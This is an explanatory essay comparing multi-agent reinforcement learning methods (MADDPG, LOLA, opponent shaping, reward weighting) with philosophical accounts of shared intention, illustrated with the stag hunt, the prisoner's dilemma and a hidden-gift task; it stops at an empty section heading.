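# Multi-agent reinforcement learning and cognitive theories of cooperation: where their assumptions differ

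## How agents are trained together and what the training takes for granted

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent here is a program that receives observations and outputs actions. Researchers have used MARL to train teams for the computer games Dota 2 and StarCraft, and to coordinate traffic lights and self-driving cars. When they want the agents to work as a team, they usually give them all the same reward and let them learn how to earn it.

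Many psychologists and philosophers hold that human cooperation takes more than a common payoff. On their accounts, people who cooperate also form a shared intention to act together, and they hold one another to it. Zhao (2023), in *Imagined We*, a master's thesis in statistics at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that a team of agents that shares a reward does not cooperate in this sense. Zhao's main objection is that multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) "pre-determines cooperation before the learning phase begins", so the agents learn how to cooperate but never whether to. This objection fits some kinds of training much better than others.

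### Reward, return and policy

At each step of reinforcement learning, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a number called the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Most methods discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 10 that arrives after 20 steps counts as about 3.6.

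A policy, in the definition of *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is the rule by which an agent decides on an action from what it observes. The standard goal of learning is a policy with the highest expected discounted return. Since the return only becomes known later, most methods learn to estimate it. The value of a state is the return that an agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and keeps to its policy afterwards. Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, stores a table of such estimates for the best policy and corrects one entry after every step:

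Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the error in the old estimate. It equals the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′, minus the current table entry. The learning rate α sets how much of this error each update corrects. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without a table, so that actions that led to high returns become more likely. Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches. One neural network, the actor, is the policy, and a second, the critic, estimates values that are used to work out how to change the actor.

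None of this requires the agent to reason well. *Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024), which recommends MARL to students of human behaviour, describes agents whose policies start as random mappings from pixels to movements. Training gradually tunes these policies towards higher expected reward. Many such agents have no model of their world to plan with. Calling them rational means that training improves their policies in this way. It doesn't imply that they think through what a partner knows or intends, as the players of classical game theory do.

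### From one agent to many

The usual model of several agents is the Markov game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function and one reward function per agent. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for every joint action, which combines one action from each agent. The reward functions Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) also depend on the joint action, so each agent's reward depends on what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

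The relationship between the agents' reward functions determines the type of game. If the rewards always sum to zero, the game is purely competitive. If the reward functions are all identical (R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ), the agents have a common reward and the game is fully cooperative. Games in between are mixed-motive, meaning that the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Zhao uses "social intentions" to mean only a stance (selfish, cooperative or competitive) that follows from how an agent's reward depends on the rewards of others.

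Under a common reward, every agent receives the team's total gain minus all the agents' effort penalties. This is easy to confuse with a split reward, in which the agents divide the gain and each subtracts only its own penalty. Suppose one of three hunters can raise the team's expected catch by 3 by running, with an effort penalty of 2. Under a common reward, running adds 3 − 2 = 1 to that hunter's expected reward, so training will favour it. Under an even split, the hunter gets a third of the extra catch but takes the whole penalty, so running changes its expected reward by 1 − 2 = −1. Training will then favour free riding, where the hunter stays put while the others run. In general, effort with penalty c and expected gain g raises an agent's expected reward under a common reward when g > c, and under an even split among n agents only when g/n > c.

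Zhao describes the common reward of cooperative MARL as "effectively sharing the reward evenly among group members". This description causes no problem when effort carries no penalty, because dividing every agent's reward by n doesn't change the ranking of policies. But when an agent's effort reduces only its own reward, as in one of Zhao's hunting experiments, splitting the reward evenly creates a mixed-motive setting rather than a fully cooperative one.

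### Learning apart, learning together

The simplest way to train several agents is to have each run a single-agent method and treat the others as part of the environment. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook revised in September 2026, shows that such an independent learner estimates the value of its actions averaged over whatever the other agents did during training. This would be an ordinary single-agent problem if the others had fixed policies, but they are learning too. An agent that has learned to pass a partner in a corridor may find the partner on the other side a thousand episodes later, and its estimates and any stored experience then describe how the partner used to behave. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep multiagent reinforcement learning*, call this the moving-target problem, in which the best policy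 changes whenever the other agents' policies do.

Independent learners can fail to coordinate even when their value estimates are correct. Suppose that two agents earn a reward if both go left or both go right, and nothing otherwise. Each may learn, accurately, that left and right are equally good, but if each then picks at random, they will choose different directions half the time. Amato notes that they would have to coordinate on one joint policy, and that their individual values don't contain the information to do it. People often face such ties, and several theories of human cooperation began from them.

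The most common approach in MARL is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use any information, including all agents' observations, actions and policies. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. According to Amato, the idea goes back to work on team decisions in the 1950s and "has never been formally defined". In actor-critic methods, the critic receives the centralised information. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that this is legitimate because the agents use only their actors during execution.

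The benefit of centralisation is less clear than its popularity suggests. Amato reports that centralised and independent critics are equivalent in theory under mild assumptions. In experiments they often perform similarly, and centralised critics sometimes do worse because information about many other agents adds noise to the updates. Independent learners also tend to train at the same time with the same algorithm, which is itself a good deal of hidden coordination.

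### MADDPG, step by step

The experiments in Zhao's thesis use one method from this family, multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), which Lowe, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017). Each agent i has an actor μᵢ, which maps the agent's own observation oᵢ to an action, and a critic Qᵢ, which takes the observations x and actions a₁, …, aₙ of all the agents as input. "Deterministic" means that the actor outputs a single action rather than a set of probabilities. Training repeats the following steps.

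1. Every agent takes the action aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ) with some random noise added, so that it tries out new behaviour.
2. The program stores the joint experience in a memory: everyone's observations, actions and rewards, and the observations that came next.
3. For each agent in turn, the program draws a random batch from the memory and computes a target for the critic, y = rᵢ + γ Q′ᵢ(x′, a′₁, …, a′ₙ). Here x′ stands for the next observations and a′₁, …, a′ₙ for the actions that the agents' policies would choose on seeing them.
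4. It adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error (y − Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ))².
5. It adjusts the actor. Agent i's stored action gives way to the one its actor would now choose, while the other agents' actions stay as they were. The program works out which small change in aᵢ would raise Qᵢ, and shifts the actor's weights that way.
6. The targets in step 3 come from slow-moving copies of the networks. After each round the copies move a small fraction τ of the way towards the current networks, which keeps the targets from jumping about.

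Lowe and colleagues give the critic every agent's action because the agents' policies keep changing during training. Given the current state and all the actions, the probability of the next state doesn't depend on which policies produced those actions, so old experience doesn't become outdated the way it does for an agent that learns independently. Lowe and colleagues stored up to a million experiences, and set the discount factor γ to 0.95 and the target networks' update rate τ to 0.01.

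The gain was clear in a task where a "speaker" agent knows which of three landmarks is correct and a "listener" has to go there. MADDPG pairs reached the correct landmark 84.0% of the time. Independent learners reached it 32.0% of the time with DDPG, the single-agent method MADDPG builds on, and between 13.6% and 24.8% of the time with four other single-agent methods. Lowe and colleagues suspect that the independent learners lacked a consistent signal, because a speaker that names the right landmark still loses reward if the listener walks the wrong way. In a chase where slower predators earn reward each time they touch a faster prey, MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey 10.3 times.

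Each agent has its own critic and reward function, so the same algorithm trains agents that cooperate, compete or do some of both. Zhao grants it some psychological realism, since each agent acts on its own observations while its evaluation takes the others into account, but objects that its planning stays "individual-centric". Step 5 supports this objection, because the critic evaluates the joint action but the actor searches only over its own part of it. The algorithm never compares combinations of actions in order to assign each agent its part.

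Zhao takes MADDPG as representative of the field, which was fair in 2017. Amato now describes it as "no longer widely used", because newer methods such as MAPPO (an actor-critic method that limits how far a policy can move in one update) often perform better. Amato also notes that MADDPG's original actors respond only to the latest observation, which is a handicap when an agent has to remember what its partners were doing. A failure of MADDPG is therefore weak evidence about MARL as a whole until someone reproduces it with a newer method.

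### The stag hunt

Zhao's example of a game in which reward-maximising learners can go wrong is the stag hunt. Two hunters choose, each without knowing the other's choice, between stag and hare. They can only bring down the stag together. With convenient numbers, the payoffs look like this:

| | Second hunter: stag | Second hunter: hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunter: stag | 4 each | first 0, second 3 |
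| First hunter: hare | first 3, second 0 | 3 each |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, since one who switches to hare lowers their payoff from 4 to 3. It is also an equilibrium for both to hunt hare, since one who switches to stag lowers their payoff from 3 to 0. Both prefer the stag equilibrium, so their interests don't conflict, but hunting stag is risky. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, stag brings 4p on average and hare brings 3 for certain, so hunting stag has the higher average payoff only when p is above 0.75.

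Two independent learners start the game with random policies, so each hunts stag about half the time. Stag then earns about 2 on average and hare earns 3, so both learners shift towards hare. As they do, p falls, stag earns even less, and the shift speeds up. Neither agent has made a mistake at any point, because each has improved its expected return given what its partner was doing.

A common reward changes when hunting stag is the better choice. Each hunter now receives the team total, which is 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare, and 3 if they differ. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag brings 8p + 3(1 − p) on average and hunting hare brings 3p + 6(1 − p), so stag is better once p exceeds 0.375. Agents that start by choosing at random, with p = 0.5, therefore already do better by hunting stag. But hare with hare is still an equilibrium, because a lone switch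 to stag cuts the team total from 6 to 3, so a pair that has settled on hare will stay there. Even when training fixes the agents' interests in advance, it doesn't guarantee that they will find the best joint policy, and to that extent Zhao's charge overstates what a common reward settles.

Some learning rules avoid the problem by being optimistic. Distributed Q-learning, which Amato describes, only revises its estimates upwards, and it relies on the assumption that a bad result probably came from a partner's exploration. In the stag hunt, a single joint success would fix the value of stag at 4, above the 3 for hare, and two such learners would hunt stag from then on. If its partner really preferred hare, the same learner would keep hunting stag alone and earn nothing.

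### Five assumptions

Nearly all MARL treats the reward as external to the agents. Hertz and colleagues describe an environment, specified by the researchers, that returns the next state, the observations and the rewards at each step. The agents have no part in deciding what counts as success. Work on intrinsic motivation relaxes this assumption slightly. In 2019, Wang and colleagues used an evolutionary process to produce internal rewards that encourage altruistic behaviour. A method called LIIR learns a separate internal reward for each agent, but it tunes those rewards to raise the external return, which remains the measure of success. Researchers can also write a human preference, such as a dislike of unequal payoffs, into the reward function by hand.

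Agents are nearly always trained to maximise this reward, but they rarely achieve the maximum. Amato knows of no MARL algorithm that is guaranteed to reach the best joint policy when agents have only partial views. The reason is the size of the search space. Over ten steps, four agents with four actions and five possible observations each have around 10 to the power of 23.5 million joint policies to choose from. Lowe and colleagues give a simpler example, in which N untrained agents have two actions each and earn a reward only if their choices match. The chance that a single trial moves their policies in the right direction shrinks in proportion to 0.5ᴺ. Wong and colleagues add that equilibrium concepts either assume unlimited computation or have been applied only in small grid worlds. When trained agents fail to cooperate in an experiment, the cause may therefore be the goal of maximising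 reward, or a search that stopped before reaching that goal.

Each agent also chooses its actions alone, at least once training is over, in both independent learning and centralised training with decentralised execution, which together cover most of the field. In fully centralised methods, one controller picks the whole team's actions, as AlphaStar did for all its units in StarCraft. Learned communication falls between the two. If messages were unlimited, instant and noiseless, agents could do no better than share everything they observe, and the team would face the same problem as a single controller. Real communication is limited, so agents in systems such as IC3Net learn when a message is worth sending. Agents in these cases don't each work out the team's best plan and then do their own part, as some philosophers think people do.

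Zhao's criticism that cooperation is settled before learning starts is accurate for team-based research, but not for mixed-motive research, the other main branch of work on cooperation that Du and colleagues identify. Amato defines cooperative MARL as the case in which all agents share a single reward. Under that definition, no agent has a reason to defect. In mixed-motive research, agents have individual rewards and can gain by exploiting others, so researchers study whether cooperation emerges. Their methods let agents choose partners, reciprocate, or take account of how others learn.

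*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in doing without a shared reward. Each agent sees only its own reward. It learns to predict how its partner will respond to each of its actions, then estimates the partner's value by applying its own value function with the two roles swapped. The agent's cooperative policy adds this estimate to its own value. A second policy subtracts it, and the agent switches between the two according to how the partner behaves. In repeated games including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, pairs following the cooperative policy learned to cooperate faster than algorithms with shared rewards, and reached higher levels of cooperation. A single switching agent could also lead an ordinary learner to cooperate when it would otherwise have defected. So far the method covers only two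 players whose situations have the same structure. One can also fairly object that a term for the partner's welfare reintroduces a cooperative aim, even though the reward itself stays individual.

The last and least visible assumption is that an agent will meet only the partners it trained with. Most teams learn by self-play, with copies of themselves or the same partners throughout. Amato stresses that even methods without any central component normally assume that all agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time, and that the convergence guarantees no longer hold if they don't. Lowe and colleagues moved partly away from fixed partners by training several policies for each agent and drawing one at random for every episode, so that no agent could adapt too closely to a single opponent. In competitive games, agents with these ensembles beat agents with a single policy. Du and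 colleagues treat cooperation with strangers as a separate challenge, in both team and mixed-motive settings, and consider the main difficulty to be exposing agents to sufficiently varied behaviour in training. An agent that meets a stranger can't rely on habits it developed with its old partners, and has to work out from a few actions what the stranger will do.

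## The view that maximising reward is enough

The simplest reply to Zhao is that agents need no special mechanism for cooperation. On this view, an agent cooperates when cooperating brings it the highest return. It will learn whatever else cooperation requires, such as predicting a partner or returning a favour, because doing so increases its return.

### One formula for rivals, strangers and teammates

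Suppose two agents receive rewards r₁ and r₂ from their environment. Instead of maximising r₁ alone, training can make agent 1 maximise a weighted sum:

u₁ = a·r₁ + b·r₂

Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives individual reward, and a = b = 1 gives common reward. With a = 1 and b = −1, the agents are pure rivals, because agent 1 gains as much from its partner's loss as from its own success. Zhao calls these three stances social intentions. Values of b in between describe partial concern or mild spite. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) describes adding a term for how others are doing as a common remedy where individual incentives conflict with the group's welfare.

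The prisoner's dilemma shows how much such a term can do. Each of two players cooperates or defects. Both get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A selfish player does better by defecting, whatever the partner does. Now let each player put weight w on the partner's payoff and 1 − w on its own. The value of each outcome to a player becomes:

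| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 5w |
| Player defects | 5 − 5w | 1 |

Against a cooperating partner, cooperating is better if 3 > 5 − 5w, which means w > 0.4. Against a defecting partner, it is better if 5w > 1, which means w > 0.2. Cooperation is therefore always best when w exceeds 0.4, even if the player doesn't trust the partner and has no promise from it. Nor does the player have to value the partner's payoff as highly as its own, which would take w = 0.5. When w is between 0.2 and 0.4, each player does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector, so the stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those where one exploits the other.

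Weighting the partner's reward achieves less in the stag hunt. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, and w is the weight on the partner's reward, hunting stag is worth 4p + 3w(1 − p) on average and hunting hare is worth 3(1 − w)p + 3(1 − p). Stag is therefore better when p > 0.75(1 − w), which gives a threshold of 0.75 under individual reward and 0.375 under common reward. Greater concern for the partner lowers the confidence a hunter needs to hunt stag. But for any w below 1, a hunter who is sure that the partner will hunt hare still does best by hunting hare, so the poorer equilibrium remains.

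In *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023) construct learners that are individually rational and still reach an efficient equilibrium together, but the learners all start with the same convention about which equilibrium to play. Theories of team reasoning directly address this choice between equilibria.

The scheme also doesn't specify where w comes from. Setting w above 0.4 in the prisoner's dilemma turns it into a different game, in which players are no longer tempted to defect. Zhao's complaint that training settles cooperation in advance is fair here.

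### What goals a reward can express

The weighted sum is one case of a broader claim. According to the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further and argued that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They expect a simple reward to be sufficient in a rich environment, because an agent can earn much reward there only by acquiring many abilities. Applied to cooperation, the argument would be that agents in a world where help is worth having will acquire whatever social abilities they need to get it.

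Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals the older hypothesis covers. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They prove that a reward can express such a goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

1. Completeness: the preferences rank every pair of options, if only as equally good.
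2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: whoever prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same coin flip between B and C.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount between 0 and 1, and does nothing else.

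The first four conditions are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice. They already guarantee a numerical utility for every history, so one could define the reward for a step as the utility it adds. But that reward might depend on everything that happened before. The fifth condition ensures that the reward depends only on the latest step.

People's goals in joint work can violate these conditions. Suppose a hunting party wants the largest catch that leaves its weakest member an expected share of at least 1. Plan A brings a catch of 5 and a share of 1. Plan B brings a catch of 10 and a share of 0, so the party prefers A. Now suppose the party must choose between a coin flip over plans A and C and a coin flip over plans B and C, where plan C brings a catch of 5 and a share of 2. The flip with A averages a catch of 5 and a share of 1.5, and the flip with B averages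 7.5 and 1. Both meet the minimum share, so the party now prefers the option with B, and this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that goals that maximise one quantity subject to a constraint can also violate continuity.

A second kind of failure concerns memory. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current step. One example is the task of taking different actions in two places, where it doesn't matter which action goes with which place. The right action in one place then depends on the action taken in the other. Promises are similar, because whether an agent should go to a meeting point may depend on what it agreed to earlier. The usual remedy is to include the earlier event in the reward function's input. A reward can then express the duty to keep a promise, provided that someone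 records the promise and sets the penalty for breaking it.

Other goals cannot be expressed as a single number. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that some philosophers consider impossible to compare, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means giving up all goals that involve such values. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) makes a related criticism of Silver and his co-authors, who treat learning with several separate objectives as a solution for special cases.

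The theorem also holds when the preferences belong to a designer rather than the agent, as they usually do in MARL. A designer can therefore train a team towards a common goal that no member represents. Most psychologists who say that cooperators share a goal mean that the partners themselves hold it.

### Whether the claim is empty

A defender of reward maximisation can answer any critic by defining a reward that is 1 for whatever an agent does and 0 for anything else. The agent then maximises reward by definition, but so does a person who keeps a promise, a person who breaks one and a stone that rolls downhill, so the definition explains none of them. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) dismisses the argument of *Reward is enough* as "so vague as to be almost meaningless" for much this reason, since the argument's evidence is that observed solutions are consistent with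 it.

Bowling and colleagues recognise that if a goal merely specifies approved behaviour, an intelligent agent has nothing to work out beyond how to follow the specification. They avoid this by defining goals as preferences over histories, before introducing any environment or policy. On that definition the reward hypothesis is not trivially true, since the hunting party's goal is a counterexample. But it is still a claim about goals, while theories of shared intention are largely about how people pursue them.

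*Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning* (Barfuss, 2021) applies the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a mind solves, the algorithm it uses and the hardware that runs the algorithm. Reward maximisation describes a problem, while a theory of shared intention can be read as describing part of an algorithm, namely what partners represent and how they use it. Both descriptions can be true of the same person, so the existence of a reward that fits human cooperation does not by itself refute the cognitive theories or make them unnecessary.

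The reward view is substantial only when researchers fix the reward and the environment beforehand and predict that training will produce cooperation. Even then, training might produce only cooperative behaviour. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* leaves open whether reward can also induce "the right kinds of attributes of cognition". The most informative tests use selfish agents, because cooperation isn't already built into their rewards.

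### Dilemmas that unfold over time

Barfuss defines a social dilemma as a situation where each agent prefers to defect whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent makes a single choice between cooperating and defecting. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) introduced sequential social dilemmas, in which agents have to learn cooperation and defection as patterns of behaviour over many steps.

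In the Gathering game, two agents collect apples for reward. Each can also tag the other with a beam, which removes it from the game for a while but earns no reward. The agents learned to leave each other alone when there were enough apples and to tag each other when apples were scarce, since an agent left on its own can collect more. Agents with larger neural networks, which can carry out more complex strategies, tagged more at every level of scarcity. In a second game, Wolfpack, where success requires close coordination, larger networks led to more cooperation.

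These experiments make the reward view concrete. In Gathering, every agent learned from its own reward throughout, and changing the supply of apples was enough to move the agents from peace to aggression. But more capable learners weren't reliably better partners. Maximising reward may be enough to produce cooperation in some environments, but it can also produce attacks in others. Many later studies of selfish learners, including the work of Morri and colleagues, continue the research programme that began with these games.

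Selfish agents also have a reason to cooperate if they meet repeatedly. Take the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 again, and a partner who plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. Steady cooperation earns 3 in every round. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperating earns 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. With a discount factor γ, defecting once earns more only if 5 > 3 + 3γ, so steady cooperation is the best reply once γ exceeds two thirds. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions for cooperation among agents that are still learning, and likewise finds that self-interested learners can come to cooperate when they value the future over short-term temptation.

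Reward-maximising learners may still fail to cooperate. In experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of γ = 0.96, two ordinary learners nearly always ended up defecting, although mutual tit-for-tat was also an equilibrium.

### Learning to influence a learner

Those experiments come from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA), who blamed the failure on the way ordinary learners treat a partner as a fixed part of the scenery. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable parameters of the two agents' policies, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be agent 1's expected return. An ordinary or "naive" learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ and takes θ₂ as given. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take a learning step of its own, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂, and tries to raise its return after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For small steps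 this adds one term to the update:

Δθ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, and δ and η are step sizes. The first term is the naive learner's update. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how a change in the partner's policy would affect agent 1's return, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in agent 1's policy would change the partner's update. Together they favour changes that lead the partner to learn behaviour that benefits agent 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, one such change is for agent 1 to cooperate only with a cooperator, so that the partner can raise its own return by cooperating more.

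Foerster and colleagues gave each agent −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents learned policies consistent with tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time and averaged −1.06 a round. Pairs of naive learners did so 20.8% of the time and averaged −1.98. An agent earned more by using LOLA than by learning naively, whichever kind of partner it faced, so a selfish agent would have reason to adopt LOLA.

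LOLA also worked, though less well, in the Coin Game. In this game, a red and a blue agent each earn a point for any coin they pick up, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took every coin they could. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, but this fell to around 60% when they had to estimate the other agent's policy from its behaviour instead of reading its parameters.

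LOLA's other weaknesses are that it looks only one learning step ahead and assumes its partner is naive. *COLA* (2022) notes that this assumption is false when two LOLA agents meet, because each expects to shape the other without being shaped itself. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes the main alternative, which treats the partner's whole course of learning as one long game. An agent trained on this game can learn how its current behaviour affects what the partner learns much later.

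Another successor, Advantage Alignment, leads back to the weighted sum. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average action. In the formula given by *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), agent i values its action at time t at

Aᵢ(t) + βγ Σⱼ [ Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aᵢ(k) ] Aⱼ(t)

where j runs over the other agents, k runs over all earlier steps, and β sets the strength of the effect. The bracket adds up how well things have gone for agent i so far, and it multiplies the action's advantage to each of the others. The weight on a partner's interests is therefore no longer a constant that a designer picks. It grows when the agent has done well and becomes negative when it has done badly. This looks a good deal like reciprocity, and it also works with more than two agents.

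### From extortion to cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why learning-aware agents cooperate. An agent that can watch a naive partner learn over many games first learns to extort it, playing so that the partner's best option is to cooperate on unfair terms. When two extorters meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and further training turns both into cooperators.

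To cooperate, learning-aware agents need experience with both naive learners and other learning-aware agents. They learned to cooperate in groups that included naive learners, but kept defecting in groups without them. LOLA combines both kinds of experience because it simulates a naive learner but starts the simulation from the actual partner's parameters. LOLA agents cooperated when they simulated a few steps, but when they simulated many, the simulated learner drifted away from the real partner, and both agents tried to extort each other and did badly.

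Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got the same effect without a dedicated mechanism for predicting how a partner learns. Their agents' policies were sequence models, which take the whole history of a game as input and can adjust to a partner during the game without changing their weights. The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half of them against another learning agent and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nothing in the input identified the partner, so an agent had to infer from the play what kind of partner it had. Although each agent maximised only its own return, the agents converged on cooperation, even with a standard actor-critic method.

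This result disappeared when agents trained only with other learners, or when they received the partner's identity or strategy at the start. In both cases they ended in mutual defection. Weis and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on agents having to infer what kind of partner they face. They argue that this need makes an agent adapt during the game, which leaves it open to extortion, and that mutual extortion then leads to cooperation. When they tested these steps separately, a new agent learned to extort a frozen copy of an adaptive one, and two such extorters became cooperative when trained against each other.

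This is the best evidence that selfish reward can be enough, at least in a two-player game with two moves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes a broader theoretical case that agents that also predict their own actions can reason about others running similar algorithms, which makes new forms of cooperation possible.

But cooperation that grows out of extortion may not extend to partners who can't resist the extortion. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce an agent's learning rule. After training, the network used only the agent's own payoffs and experience. After 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma against an agent with this rule, a naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while the agent cooperated in 16.4%. Two agents using the rule reached 99.8% cooperation by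 the end.

The second result is weaker support for the reward view than it seems. Whenever training paired the rule with itself, Lee and colleagues gave each agent the average of their two returns. That is a common reward, or w = 0.5 in the weighted sum, so the cooperation between copies didn't come from selfish reward alone. Selfish reward alone did produce the exploitation of the naive learner, which a critic can reasonably cite as a difference in behaviour, and not just in description, between such agents and people who feel bound to a partner.

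### The hidden gift

Reciprocity also depends on agents being able to see what others do for them. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, designed a task where they can't. Two agents move around a small grid with a single key and a locked door for each agent. An agent that opens its own door immediately receives 0.5. If both doors are open within 150 steps, each agent receives another 1.0, so whoever uses the key first has to drop it for the other. The dropped key is a hidden gift because each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner has already held it.

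Once an agent has opened its door, it loses nothing by dropping the key and stands to gain 1.0. It has no temptation to keep the key, so this should be an easy case on the weighted-sum account. Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms, including MAPPO and several others built for teams, with 10 runs each and 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel environments. With all nine, the agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random, which rarely succeeded. With four of the algorithms, the agents practically stopped dropping the key.

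In follow-up tests on four of the nine algorithms, showing agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. Agents trained by a plain policy-gradient method did far better than chance when they could see their own last action, though their success varied widely. This information let their memory connect dropping the key with the later reward. The three team algorithms tested, including MAPPO, still failed when given the same information.

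Malenfant and Richards then derived a LOLA-inspired correction to the policy gradient. A version that uses only the agent's own policy succeeded most consistently. LOLA could also solve the task, but less consistently. The correction requires the designer to know beforehand which part of the reward is individual and which is collective.

The reward in this task was correct: dropping the key after use leads to a higher return, so the agents that kept it were failing to maximise. The experiment undermines the expectation that agents will acquire whatever abilities they need to maximise their reward. These agents needed to remember their own last action, which is a modest ability, but the researchers had to supply it. However, the agents that succeeded did so without any shared intention. Malenfant and Richards suggest that agents able to communicate might find the task easier, since they could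 commit to leaving the key before either picked it up.

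## The view that cooperation needs a shared intention

The agents that solved the hidden-gift task each did something that helped the other, but many philosophers would deny that they solved the task together. Strangers on a crowded pavement similarly adjust their steps to each other without being out for a walk together.

Philosophers disagree about what has to be added, but most accept two claims that are hard to reconcile. According to *Collective Intentionality*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accept some version of the claim that shared intentions do not reduce to individual ones, and most also accept that every intention belongs to some individual's mind.

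One example can illustrate all the main accounts. Vera and Paul are carrying a heavy table up the stairs. On the landing halfway up, Paul puts down his end and walks off.

### Intending in the first person plural

Searle (2010), in *Collective Intentions and Actions*, first published in 1990, held that "we intend" expresses a primitive state of mind, one that cannot be analysed into a set of "I intend" states. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, sets out the argument. People sitting in a park all run to a central shelter when it starts to rain, and each would run there whatever the others did. Now suppose the same people are dancers in an outdoor ballet whose choreography brings them to the same spot by the same movements. Only the dancers act collectively, and since the movements match, the difference must lie in what the people intend.

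People can know one another's aims without sharing an intention. Searle imagined business graduates who each intend to serve humanity by pursuing their own interests, and who believe that their classmates intend the same. In his view, they are not serving humanity together unless they have made a pact to do so.

As Ludwig reports, Searle placed two constraints on any account of shared intention. First, it may not invoke a group mind, because all minds are individual minds. Second, what a person intends can't depend on whether that person is right about the world, so Vera could have a we-intention even if she were hallucinating Paul. Searle therefore located the whole we-intention in each participant's mind. Vera intends that "we" carry the table, and she lifts her end as her part of their carrying it.

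On this view, people cooperate only if each intends their action as part of something they are doing together. In Searle's example, Jones stirs a hollandaise sauce while Smith pours in the ingredients. If each intends only his own action, and merely takes advantage of what the other happens to be doing, they are not making the sauce together, even if each intends his action to produce a sauce.

When Paul walks off, his we-intention ends, while Vera's may continue unchanged. She is now wrong about what "we" are doing, but the analysis of her state of mind doesn't imply that Paul is answerable to her.

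### Plans that interlock

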